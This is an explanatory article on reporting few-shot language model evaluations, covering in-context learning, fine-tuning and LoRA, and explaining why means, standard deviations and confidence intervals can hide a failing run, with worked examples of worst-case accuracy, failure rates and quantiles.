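# Reporting worst-case accuracy and run-to-run variance in few-shot evaluation of language models

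## What is measured when a language model is tested with few labelled examples?

Few-shot evaluation tests a language model on a task for which it has only a few labelled examples. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next in a passage. A labelled example is an input with its correct answer, such as a film review marked "positive". Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, put the typical number at 0 to 50 examples per class, where a class is one of the possible answers.

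The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Because the model has so little data to learn from, its accuracy can change with a different choice of examples or a different random seed. Researchers therefore run the test a few times and commonly report the average. The same runs also give the worst-case accuracy (the lowest result) and the run-to-run variance (how much the results differ).

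Suppose a developer wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and has 16 labelled reviews, eight of each kind. The developer has another 200 reviews whose labels stay hidden from the model until scoring. Papers differ in whether they count labelled examples in total or per class. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used 16 examples in total for its main comparison. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) used 16 per class, or 32 reviews for a two-way choice.

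### In-context learning

The first route puts the sixteen labelled reviews into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Each review is written in a fixed pattern, for instance the review followed by "It was great" or "It was terrible". A labelled example in the prompt is called a demonstration. The test review comes after the demonstrations, in the same pattern but without the final word. The model assigns a probability to "great" and to "terrible", and the more probable word gives the predicted label. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, do not change.

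Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave it as many demonstrations as its prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) describes in-context learning as the dominant way to adapt a language model without changing its weights.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. Comparing the probabilities of two labels always produces one of them as the answer. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead let the model write up to three tokens (word pieces), matched the first word to a label, and excluded answers that matched no label from its metrics. Excluding these answers can give the same model with the same prompt a higher accuracy than counting them as errors.

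### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The second route uses the sixteen reviews to change the weights. The model reads a training review and assigns probabilities to the labels. A training algorithm measures how far these are from the correct answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The algorithm goes through the same few reviews many times; Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues used 40 passes. At test time the model sees only the new review. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

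Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer, with random initial weights, that turns the model's internal state into a label. For a two-way task on RoBERTa-large, the model that Gao and colleagues used, this layer has 2,048 weights to learn from about 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new weights because it keeps the "It was great" pattern and uses the model's existing word probabilities.

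Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is, up to a scaling constant,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, holds about 151 million weights. With $r = 2$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 49,152. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the product $BA$ is zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

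*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, describes LoRA as the leading method of its kind and reports that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. Even the small datasets had thousands of examples, however, and the supervised experiments measured the training objective instead of accuracy. The results therefore don't show whether the two methods are equally good, or equally consistent from run to run, with sixteen reviews.

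### Configurations and runs

Both routes leave the developer with choices to make before any score exists. One full set of choices is a configuration, written $c$.

| Part of $c$ | In-context learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | which sixteen reviews go into the prompt | which sixteen reviews train the model |
| Order | their order in the prompt | the order in which training visits them |
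| Prompt format | the wording and layout around the reviews and the question | the same, where the method uses a pattern |
| Seed | random draws and shuffles of the examples | draws and shuffles, plus the starting values of new weights |
| Settings | number of demonstrations, rule for reading the answer | step size, number of passes, $r$ for LoRA |

A run adapts the model under one configuration and scores it once on the test set. With $m$ test questions, the accuracy of the run is

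$$A(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_j(c) = y_j\right],$$

where $y_j$ is the correct label of question $j$, $\hat{y}_j(c)$ is the model's answer under configuration $c$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model labels 168 of the 200 test reviews correctly, $A(c) = 0.84$, or 84%.

The seed is the part of $c$ that papers use most loosely. It is a number that starts a random number generator. Reusing a seed reproduces the same random choices, but the code determines what those choices are. The five seeds in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* determine which demonstrations enter the prompt. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) drew its training data with seed 123, then repeated the fine-tuning with seeds 48 and 37 to account for chance in the draw. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach,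 Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020), the dataset stays the same and the seed changes only the randomness of training. "Averaged over five seeds" can therefore describe different experiments, so a reader has to look up what varied.

Some studies vary several parts of $c$ at once. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues combined ten sampled sets of examples with three prompt patterns on most of their tasks, which gives 30 runs for each method and number of examples.

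To evaluate GPT-3, Brown and colleagues drew new demonstrations at random for every test question, so a single pass over the test set used hundreds of different sets of demonstrations. The accuracy is an average over both questions and sets of demonstrations. It does not measure how accurate the model would be if a developer chose one set of sixteen reviews and used it for every input, as developers ordinarily do.

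### The mean and the standard deviation

For $n$ runs with configurations $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the mean accuracy is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(c_i).$$

Three runs at 88%, 84% and 80% have a mean of 84%. The sample standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from that mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A(c_i) - \bar{A}\right)^2}.$$

In the example, the deviations from the mean are 4, 0 and −4 points. Their squares add up to 32, dividing by $n - 1 = 2$ gives 16, and the square root gives a standard deviation of 4 points. The divisor is $n - 1$ because the mean is calculated from the same three runs, and so lies closer to them than the true mean over all possible configurations would. Dividing by $n$ instead gives 3.3 points. This difference is negligible with hundreds of runs, but with three it can change how steady a method looks, so a paper should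 state which divisor it uses.

Over five random draws of the film-review data, Gao and colleagues report that in-context learning averaged 84.8% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and standard fine-tuning averaged 81.4% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. These scores come from RoBERTa-large, which is small and old by present standards, so they are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still report results this way, though. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), for example, gives means and standard deviations over three LoRA runs.

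### Guessing, and always giving the same answer

A model's accuracy should be compared with that of random guessing. Guessing uniformly at random among $k$ labels is right $1/k$ of the time on average, which is 50% for film reviews labelled positive or negative. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show that this holds however unevenly the labels occur. They also stress that a single guesser can score above or below this average, because its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. On 100 two-way questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 points, so a score of 55% on 100 reviews is little evidence that a model has learned anything. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

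A second baseline is the majority classifier, which ignores the input and always predicts the most common class. Its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set. On the film-review task in Gao and colleagues, it scores 50.9%, almost the same as random guessing. On SciTail, one of the datasets in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, it scores 63%, so a model that scores 60% there does better than random guessing but worse than the majority classifier.

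Researchers usually use this second floor to recognise a failed run. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow count a fine-tuning run as failed if its accuracy at the end of training is no higher than the majority classifier's. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) sets its threshold close to that level, then removes the failed runs and averages five successful ones. This average estimates the expected accuracy when training succeeds, so it differs from $\bar{A}$, which includes all runs.

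When classes differ in size, many papers report macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) with recall (the share of the class's members that the model identifies). Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with every class weighted equally. On a test set that is 90% positive, a model that always answers "positive" has 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only about 47%.

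F1 for a single class lacks this protection. On MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences paraphrase each other, Gao and colleagues report an F1 of 81.2 for the majority classifier, while the best few-shot method in their main results scored 78.1. On QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, the majority classifier's F1 is 0.0 because it never predicts "duplicate", the class being scored.

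### Three averages in one number

A single published figure can average over three different things:

- **Test questions.** $A(c)$ is already an average of ones and zeros within one run.
- **Runs.** $\bar{A}$ averages $A(c)$ over configurations for one task.
- **Tasks.** A headline score often averages $\bar{A}$ over a collection of datasets.

Gao and colleagues' best-known result, an average gain of 11 points over standard fine-tuning, combines results across the questions in each test set, five draws of the data, and fifteen tasks. Results on individual tasks can differ greatly from that average. With hand-written prompts and added demonstrations, the score on SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) rose from 48.4 to 79.7, while the score on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) fell from 33.9 to 18.7. The average also mixes units, since the CoLA score is a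 correlation coefficient and most of the others are accuracies. Brown and colleagues, who combined 42 benchmarks in one chart of GPT-3's performance, warned readers against treating the aggregate as a rigorous benchmark.

Variation also depends on whether it is measured in the overall score or in individual answers. If two runs each get 168 of the 200 reviews right, the standard deviation of their accuracy is zero. But if their 32 mistakes fall on different reviews, the two models disagree on 64 reviews. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow formally distinguish the variance of accuracy over runs, which measures how much the score changes, from the variance on each test point averaged over the points, which measures how much the answers change. A developer who replaces one fine-tuned model with another may care about how much the answers change, but papers nearly always report the variation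 in accuracy.

### Why researchers average over repeated draws

Researchers began drawing several sets of labelled examples to guard against luck. If one method receives sixteen typical reviews and its rival sixteen odd ones, the difference in their scores reflects the reviews rather than the methods. Some earlier work dealt with this by giving every method the same fixed set. Gao and colleagues argued against this because results can change dramatically with a new sample. Using several sets, they argued, gives a more reliable estimate of performance and also some idea of the variance, which a single set cannot provide.

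Image recognition researchers had adopted repeated draws earlier and on a larger scale. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) averaged accuracy over 600 small test problems, each with its own labelled examples and test images, and gave 95% confidence intervals. These intervals express the uncertainty of the mean, not how much accuracy varied between problems.

Most work on language models has used far fewer draws, largely because each extra draw can mean fine-tuning a model again or searching for a new prompt. *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) compared six earlier evaluation set-ups and found that two used a single draw per task, two used five, one used ten and one used 1,000. All six published averages, and four added standard deviations. Bragg and colleagues warned that a handful of draws gives imprecise estimates, and chose 90 for their own benchmark as a compromise.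 They also asked researchers to test all methods on the same draws and publish the result of every draw. Recent studies still fall well short of this. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, repeated each experiment three times.

Averaging over several runs makes a comparison fairer than relying on a single lucky or unlucky draw, but many papers do nothing else about randomness. Of the 415 papers that Pecher and colleagues surveyed, 254 recognised that randomness affects results but did not investigate it further. These papers typically report one aggregated value from several runs.

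## How can a good average hide a failing run, and when does that matter?

Suppose the developer with the film reviews wants to compare in-context learning (method A) with fine-tuning (method B). The developer runs each method ten times, drawing sixteen new labelled reviews for each run, and scores every run on the same 200 test reviews. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
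|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 84 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 87 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 52 | 88 |
| Method B | 80 | 81 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 81 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 77 |

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 82.0 | 10.6 | 52 | 88 |
| Method B | 80.0 | 1.6 | 77 | 82 |

A wins by two points on the mean alone. But in run 9, A scored 52%, roughly what a coin toss would get. This barely shows in the mean because each run counts for only a tenth of it. A's other nine runs average 85.3, so run 9 falls 33.3 points short of them and lowers the mean by 3.3 points. In general, one run that falls $d$ points short of the others lowers the mean of $n$ runs by $d/n$. With one such failure in 100 runs, the mean would drop by a third of a point. Averaging over tasks shrinks the effect further. If A had this bad run on one task out of fifteen, its average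 over tasks would fall by about 0.2 points.

Run 9 does raise A's standard deviation. It contributes 900 of the 1,020 points in the sum of squared deviations, and without it A's standard deviation would be 1.6, the same as B's. But a large standard deviation doesn't show whether one run failed or all the runs varied widely. A method that scored 72% in five runs and 92% in the other five would have the same mean as A and a standard deviation of 10.5, with no run near chance. "82.0 ± 10.6" suggests runs scattered between about 71% and 93%, whereas nine of A's runs lie between 83% and 88% and the tenth is at 52%.

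### The case for reporting the worst draw

The explicit argument for making the worst run a standard measure comes from an image recognition paper, *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (Fu, Cao and Wu, 2022). It used a common test in which a model sees one labelled photograph from each of five classes of object, then sorts 75 new photographs into those classes. Each draw picks the classes and photographs at random. Over 500 draws, a method called LR-DC averaged 68.96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.07 to 69.85. Its best draw came close to 100%, and its worst scored 37.33%.

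An interval less than two points wide seems hard to square with a score 32 points below the mean. The two are compatible because the interval describes the mean and not the single draws. Suppose single draws have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The variance of a sum of $n$ independent draws is $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$. The mean therefore has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. About 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the half-width of the interval is

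$$Z = 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma = \frac{Z\sqrt{n}}{1.96}.$$

For LR-DC, $Z$ is 0.89 and $n$ is 500, so $\sigma$ is about 10.2 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, as Fu and colleagues found, only about one draw in fifteen lands inside the "95%" interval. Enough further draws would make the interval arbitrarily narrow without making the next single draw any easier to predict.

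*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains the same distinction with blood sugar. In a sample of 36 people, the average was 106 mg/dL and the standard deviation was 30. The standard error is $30/\sqrt{36} = 5$, so the 95% interval for the mean is 96 to 116, while about 95% of the people fall between 46 and 166. A doctor who expected the next patient to be between 96 and 116 would be wrong about three times in four. Habibzadeh adds that many authors report the standard error because it makes their data look less variable.

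Papers also differ in how many draws they make, so the widths of their intervals are not comparable. Fu and colleagues list one method, MixtFSL, with a half-width of 0.79 and another, CGCS, with 0.20. CGCS has a slightly larger standard deviation, 10.20 against 9.87, so its narrower interval does not mean it is steadier. The formula above implies about 600 draws for MixtFSL and about 10,000 for CGCS, which accounts for the difference in width.

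In the ten-run table, the standard error is 3.4 points for A and 0.5 for B. The 95% intervals are 75.4 to 88.6 for A and 79.0 to 81.0 for B, using a multiplier of 1.96 (strictly, ten runs require a slightly larger one). A's interval does not show that a run scored 52%. B's interval excludes four of its ten runs, even though B's accuracy varies very little between runs.

Even people trained in statistics seem to misjudge results when they can't see how much individual outcomes vary. In three randomised experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues showed medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty the same findings plotted in different ways. People who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate could greatly overestimate the effect of a treatment. Those who also saw the variation in outcomes judged it more accurately.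 The experiments did not involve benchmark scores, but a paper that reports only a mean and a confidence interval similarly leaves out how much individual runs vary.

The usual confidence interval can also be too narrow for the mean itself. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that researchers who make hundreds of draws from one dataset reuse the same images. The interval then reflects the variation between draws from those images, but not the variation that would come from collecting different images. On a set of 840 texture photographs, one method scored 79.6 ± 0.5 over 600 overlapping draws. When Lafargue and colleagues allowed each photograph into only one draw, it scored 84.0 ± 4.5. The problem goes away with enough data. On a collection of 7.7 million drawings, the interval without reuse was narrower because the researchers could make many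 more separate draws.

### How strong is the evidence that the rankings differ?

Reporting a method's worst draw as well as its mean is most useful when the two measures rank methods differently. Fu and colleagues accept that the two tend to rise together, but they found exceptions. In their main example, the method S2M2_R has a mean 3.64 points below LR-DC's (64.93 against 68.57), but its worst draw is 0.25 points higher (37.58 against 37.33).

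This reversal is weaker than it looks, because Fu and colleagues took the means from the original publications and the minima from their own reruns. Elsewhere they list a baseline with exactly the same minima as S2M2_R and a mean of 67.86. With that mean, the gap to LR-DC is about one point. The difference in the minima is also tiny, since each of the 75 test images is worth 1.33 points.

Better evidence comes from a comparison where the researchers measured both the means and the minima themselves, using the same 500 draws. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, they first trained only the new output layer, then trained the last group of layers along with it. Mean accuracy rose from 59.53 to 60.09, while accuracy on the worst draw fell from 30.42 to 25.60. The two measures therefore conflict, but on very little data. The average of the ten worst draws fell only from 35.09 to 34.55, so most of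 the decline was in a single draw out of 500.

The small test sets also make the worst draws look worse than they are. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) treats the score of each draw as a true accuracy plus noise from having only a few test images. Let $a$ be the mean of the true accuracies, $\sigma_a^2$ their variance and $Q$ the number of test images. The variance of the measured scores is then

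$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{a(1-a) - \sigma_a^2}{Q}.$$

With LR-DC's figures and $Q = 75$, the second term makes up about a quarter of the variance, and the standard deviation of the true accuracies is about 8.7 points instead of 10.2. Even a method with a true accuracy of 69% in every draw would probably have a worst score of around 53% over 500 draws, just by chance in which 75 images it was tested on. LR-DC's worst score of 37% is well below that, so its true accuracy does vary between draws, but part of the gap between 69% and 37% is noise.

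The classes also change from draw to draw. The worst draw may have contained five kinds of object that are hard to tell apart, whereas a developer who sorts film reviews always has the same two classes. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, kept the classes fixed and changed only the labelled images. To search for the worst set, they started with random images, tried each of 400 candidates for one class, kept the one that lowered accuracy most, and then moved to the next class. With one labelled image for each of five classes, a method that averaged 70.8% on random images fell to 5.3% on the worst set they found, far below the 20% expected from guessing. With ten images per class, the average was 87.1% and the worst was 22.2%.

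So the labelled examples alone can make a run fail. We can learn little from the search about how often this happens, but Agarwal and colleagues say that such images are not common. They also reported worst, average and best accuracy side by side and argued that we need to know the range for safety-critical uses. Their paper came out a year before Fu and colleagues described themselves as the first, to their knowledge, to advocate worst-case accuracy in this field.

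*Instance-based Max-margin for Practical Few-shot Recognition* (Fu, Zhu and Wu, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, recommends getting round the instability by testing on hundreds of classes at once. The standard deviation between draws is then mostly below one point, and three draws are enough. With 200 classes, an unlucky photograph for one class hardly changes the overall accuracy. This makes methods easier to compare, but no steadier for someone who has only two classes.

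### Does running once make the worst case matter most?

Fu, Cao and Wu argue that the worst case matters more than the average because, in most real applications, a user can adapt the model only once and might be unlucky. The user cannot try 500 draws and keep a good one. They therefore consider a product with an acceptable worst case better than one that usually does well but occasionally fails disastrously.

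A user often gets only one run, and its accuracy can be far from the mean. With method A, it will be something like 85% or something like 52%, and almost certainly not 82%. Even so, the mean can be the right basis for choosing a method. Suppose the value of a run to the user is $v(x) = a + bx$, where $x$ is its accuracy and $b$ is positive, so that every additional correct answer is worth the same. If the ten runs are typical, the expected value of a single run is $a + b\bar{A}$, where $\bar{A}$ is the mean. This value doesn't depend on the number of runs, so a user with these preferences, called risk-neutral, should choose A over B for its higher mean, whether for one run or for a thousand.

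A also looks good when we compare single runs. Its nine good runs all beat B's best run, so a random run of A beats a random run of B nine times in ten.

Judging a method only by its minimum accuracy also has drawbacks. If a researcher makes 500 draws, a user who makes one has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of doing as badly as the worst of them. The minimum can fall but never rise as the researcher makes more draws, so a thoroughly tested method will tend to look worse than one tested with only five runs.

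The argument is persuasive because it rests on the assumption that a failing run would be disastrous. A user with only one run cannot average out a bad result, but whether that matters depends on the consequences of the result.

### When a failing run costs more than its share

**Value that is not linear in accuracy.** Suppose the developer's employer will use the classifier only if it gets at least 75% of reviews right. Nine of A's ten runs pass, and all ten of B's do. If all passing classifiers are equally valuable, B is the better choice despite its lower mean. But this result depends heavily on the threshold.

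| Lowest acceptable accuracy | Runs of A that pass | Runs of B that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 10 |
| 80% | 9 | 7 |
| 83% | 9 | 0 |

With a limit of 80% or 83%, A is the safer method even though its worst run is very poor. For this kind of user, the relevant measure is therefore the failure rate, the share of runs below the limit, rather than the minimum. Calculating the failure rate requires knowing the limit.

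Failure can also carry a fixed penalty, such as a lost client. Let the penalty be worth $K$ points of accuracy, on top of the accuracy the failing run loses. A fails one time in ten, so its expected value is $82 - 0.1K$, while B's is 80. The two are equal at $K = 20$, and B is better with any larger penalty.

The failure rate matters even when comparing only mean accuracy. If A scores 85.3% when it works and 52% when it fails, and fails with probability $p$, its true mean is $85.3 - 33.3p$. This drops below B's 80% once $p$ exceeds 16%. A true failure rate of 20% could easily produce one failure in ten runs, so A's two-point lead is uncertain.

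Suppose the developer draws one set of demonstrations and uses it to label 10,000 reviews. A will probably make around 1,470 errors, but one time in ten it will make 4,800. B will make between 1,800 and 2,300. If the developer instead drew new demonstrations for every review, as Brown and colleagues did, A would make close to 1,800 errors almost every time.

The expected number of errors under A is 1,800 either way, so a risk-neutral developer still has no reason to switch to B. But with one fixed draw, a bad draw produces many errors together. If a thousand companies each adapt a model with method A, about a hundred of them will have a classifier that is no better than guessing, and the 82% average doesn't help them. A supplier serving all thousand companies may be satisfied with the average and still have about a hundred dissatisfied customers.

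The worst case hardly matters to a developer who can recognise run 9 as a failure, discard it and draw again. Redrawing until a run succeeds gives A an average of 85.3% and takes only about 1.1 draws on average. With at most one redraw, the average is still 85.0%. For this developer, A is better than B by more than five points.

The developer can recognise a failing run by testing it on labelled reviews left out of the prompt, known as validation examples. With 20 of them, the developer could redraw the demonstrations whenever the model gets fewer than 14 right. A run with a true accuracy of 52% would pass this check about 8% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would fail it about 2% of the time. The check is good, but it needs labelled reviews beyond the sixteen in the prompt, and a developer who had them might prefer to use them as demonstrations. Some failures can be spotted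 without labels, such as when the model calls every review positive.

Without a check, the failing classifier goes into service. How bad that is depends on whether a person reviews its output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, can succeed on 90% of tasks, fail unpredictably on the rest, and still be a useful assistant because someone reviews its work. The same agent can be unacceptable when it acts alone. Their 90% refers to tasks, not configurations, but the reasoning carries over. If half the labels are wrong, an editor who reads every one will notice within minutes, but a program that deletes all reviews labeled "negative" will keep acting on the wrong labels.

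Rabanser and colleagues combine several aspects of reliability into one average but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average score. They also ran each task five times with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another.

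### Choosing a measure for the purpose

A few researchers have tried to say which summary suits which reader. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did so for the wording of instructions. They had language models perform the same tasks under many paraphrases of each instruction, and concluded that no single summary of the results would serve everyone. They proposed three measures:

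- **Maximum**, for a developer who is building one application. The developer writes the instruction once and users never see it, so the score of the best wording is the one that counts. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking that wording on fresh test data.
- **Average**, for the makers of language models, who want to show how a new model copes with wordings in general.
- **A combined score**, for someone choosing a model for a platform with many different uses. It is the maximum multiplied by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average, so a model loses marks if its best wording is much better than its usual one.

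The choice between reporting maximum and average accuracy can matter a great deal. On a rhyme-finding task, two of the 16 models in the main comparison reached 74% with the best wording of the instruction but averaged only 17% and 15% across wordings. They ranked first by maximum accuracy, yet most developers who wrote a single instruction without testing it would have seen much lower accuracy.

None of the three measures reports the worst case. If we apply them to the ten-run table, treating configurations like wordings, A scores higher on all three: 88 against 82 on the maximum, 82 against 80 on the average, and 0.83 against 0.80 on the combined score. The combined score is meant to reward robustness, but it reflects bad runs only through the average, which can hide a rare failure.

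Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose estimating the whole distribution of scores over prompts, including the low end, and using the part that fits the user. The median represents typical performance, and the score that only 5% of prompts exceed represents what an expert prompt writer could achieve. For products aimed at the general public, they suggest the score that 95% of prompts exceed, because many users have no experience writing prompts. With only ten runs, the two extreme figures are the highest and lowest scores, so a company with a consumer product would compare the lowest scores, 52 and 77, and choose B.

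These proposals and the cases above lead to different choices from the same twenty numbers.

| Who is choosing | Measure that fits | Better method in the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with one draw, for whom each correct answer is worth the same | Mean | A, 82.0 against 80.0 |
| A developer who needs 75% and cannot check the result | Share of runs that reach 75% | B, 10 of 10 against 9 of 10 |
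| A developer who can detect a failed run and redraw | Mean of the runs that are kept | A, 85.3 against 80.0 |
| A developer who can test many prompts and keep one | Best run, confirmed on fresh data | A, 88 against 82 |
| A company whose customers write their own prompts | Low end of the distribution | B, 77 against 52 |
| An operator of an unattended system in which one failure is very costly | Failure rate and worst case | B, no failures against one |

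*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses a test from finance called second-order stochastic dominance. If one option passes the test against another, every risk-averse person who prefers higher scores should choose it, however strong or weak their aversion to risk. For two methods with ten runs each, the test compares their worst runs, then the averages of their two worst runs, then of their three worst, and so on up to all ten. To pass, a method must be at least as good as the other at every step.

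Whether A or B is ahead depends on how many of the worst runs are averaged. B's worst run is 25 points better than A's, and B stays ahead for averages of up to the six worst runs, where it scores 79.0 against A's 78.8. A is ahead when seven or more are averaged, with 79.9 against 79.3 at seven. A mildly cautious user can therefore reasonably choose A, and a very cautious user can choose B.

Nitsure and colleagues warn that accounting for risk by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can contradict the preferences of risk-averse people, because the standard deviation also penalizes unusually good results. For example, if one method scores 80% in every run and another scores 80% in nine runs and 100% in the tenth, the second is never worse. But the second has a mean of 82.0% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so subtracting one standard deviation gives it 75.7%,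 compared with 80% for the first.

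## How are worst-case accuracy and spread calculated?

Most of these measures use the run accuracies sorted from lowest to highest, written $A_{(1)} \le A_{(2)} \le \dots \le A_{(n)}$. In the ten-run table, method A's sorted scores are 52, 83, 84, 84, 85, 85, 86, 86, 87 and 88. Method B's are 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 80, 81, 81, 82 and 82.

| Measure | Formula | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
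| Worst-case accuracy (minimum) | $A_{(1)}$ | 52 | 77 |
| Mean of the three worst runs | $\frac{1}{3}(A_{(1)}+A_{(2)}+A_{(3)})$ | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| 10th percentile, without interpolation | $A_{(\lceil 0.1n \rceil)}$ | 52 | 77 |
| 10th percentile, with linear interpolation | position $1+0.1(n-1)$ in the sorted list | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| Spread | $A_{(n)}-A_{(1)}$ | 36 | 5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | $\bar{A}-s$ | 71.4 | 78.4 |
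| Mean minus three standard deviations | $\bar{A}-3s$ | 50.1 | 75.1 |

The minimum means little unless the reader knows which configurations it covers. A's 52% is the lowest accuracy across ten random draws of sixteen reviews, all with the same prompt format and settings. More draws or other formats could lower it.

The mean of the $k$ worst runs depends less on a single score:

$$\mathrm{ACC}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_{(i)}.$$

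$\mathrm{ACC}_k$, the mean accuracy of the $k$ worst of $n$ draws, is the minimum when $k = 1$ and the ordinary mean when $k = n$. Fu and colleagues report both $\mathrm{ACC}_1$ and $\mathrm{ACC}_{10}$ over 500 draws and conclude that the two measures rank methods consistently, though their figures contain an exception. Negative-Cosine's worst draw scored well below MixtFSL's (24.27% against 30.67%), but the mean of its ten worst draws was slightly higher (36.13% against 35.07%).

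A low quantile is the accuracy that a chosen share of runs fall at or below. For a share of 10%, it is the 10th percentile. With only ten runs, its value can depend on the rule used to calculate it. One rule takes the lowest score that at least 10% of the runs fall at or below, which is the minimum. NumPy, a widely used Python library, interpolates by default. For A, it uses position 1.9 in the sorted list, nine tenths of the way from 52 to 83, and returns 79.9. B therefore scores 25 points higher than A under the first rule, but two points lower under the second. The choice of rule hardly matters with hundreds of runs whose scores lie close together. With ten runs and one failure, interpolation can give a score in the gap between the failed run and the rest.

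One bad run can greatly increase the spread. Without run 9, A's spread would be 5 points, the same as B's. One unusually good run can increase the spread just as much, so a report should give the minimum as well.

### Estimating the low end from the mean and standard deviation

Many papers give only a mean and a standard deviation, so readers have to estimate the low end by subtracting standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of runs fall more than one standard deviation below the mean, and 0.135%, or one in 740, fall more than three below it.

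Fu and colleagues use the mean accuracy minus three standard deviations to approximate the worst case, because a training algorithm cannot directly optimise the worst draw. For LR-DC, their main example, this gives 37.7%, and the worst of 500 draws was 37.3%. For Negative-Cosine, it gives 31.4%, which is seven percentage points above the worst draw.

Accuracies need not follow a normal distribution. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives a guarantee for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

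$$\Pr(X \le \mu - t\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+t^2} \quad \text{for any } t > 0.$$

For $t = 3$ the bound is 10%, and for $t = 1$ it is 50%. Without the normal assumption, a result at least three standard deviations below the mean could occur as often as once in ten runs, instead of once in 740.

The ten-run table is very close to this extreme case. Suppose a share $p$ of runs fail, each scoring $D$ points less than the successful ones, and ignore the small differences within each group. The mean is then $pD$ below the successful score, and the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The failed runs lie $(1-p)D$ below the mean, which in standard deviations is

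$$\frac{(1-p)D}{D\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this equals 3, so a tenth of all runs score three standard deviations below the mean, the largest share the inequality allows. At other failure rates, the estimate differs from the failed runs' score. In the table below, successful runs score 85.3% and failed runs 52%.

| Share of runs that fail | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus three standard deviations |
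|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 82.0 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| 20% | 78.6 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

The estimate is 23 points too high when failures are rare, so a reader would conclude that the method's accuracy almost never drops below 75%. When failures are common, the estimate is 13 points too low, and no run has an accuracy that low.

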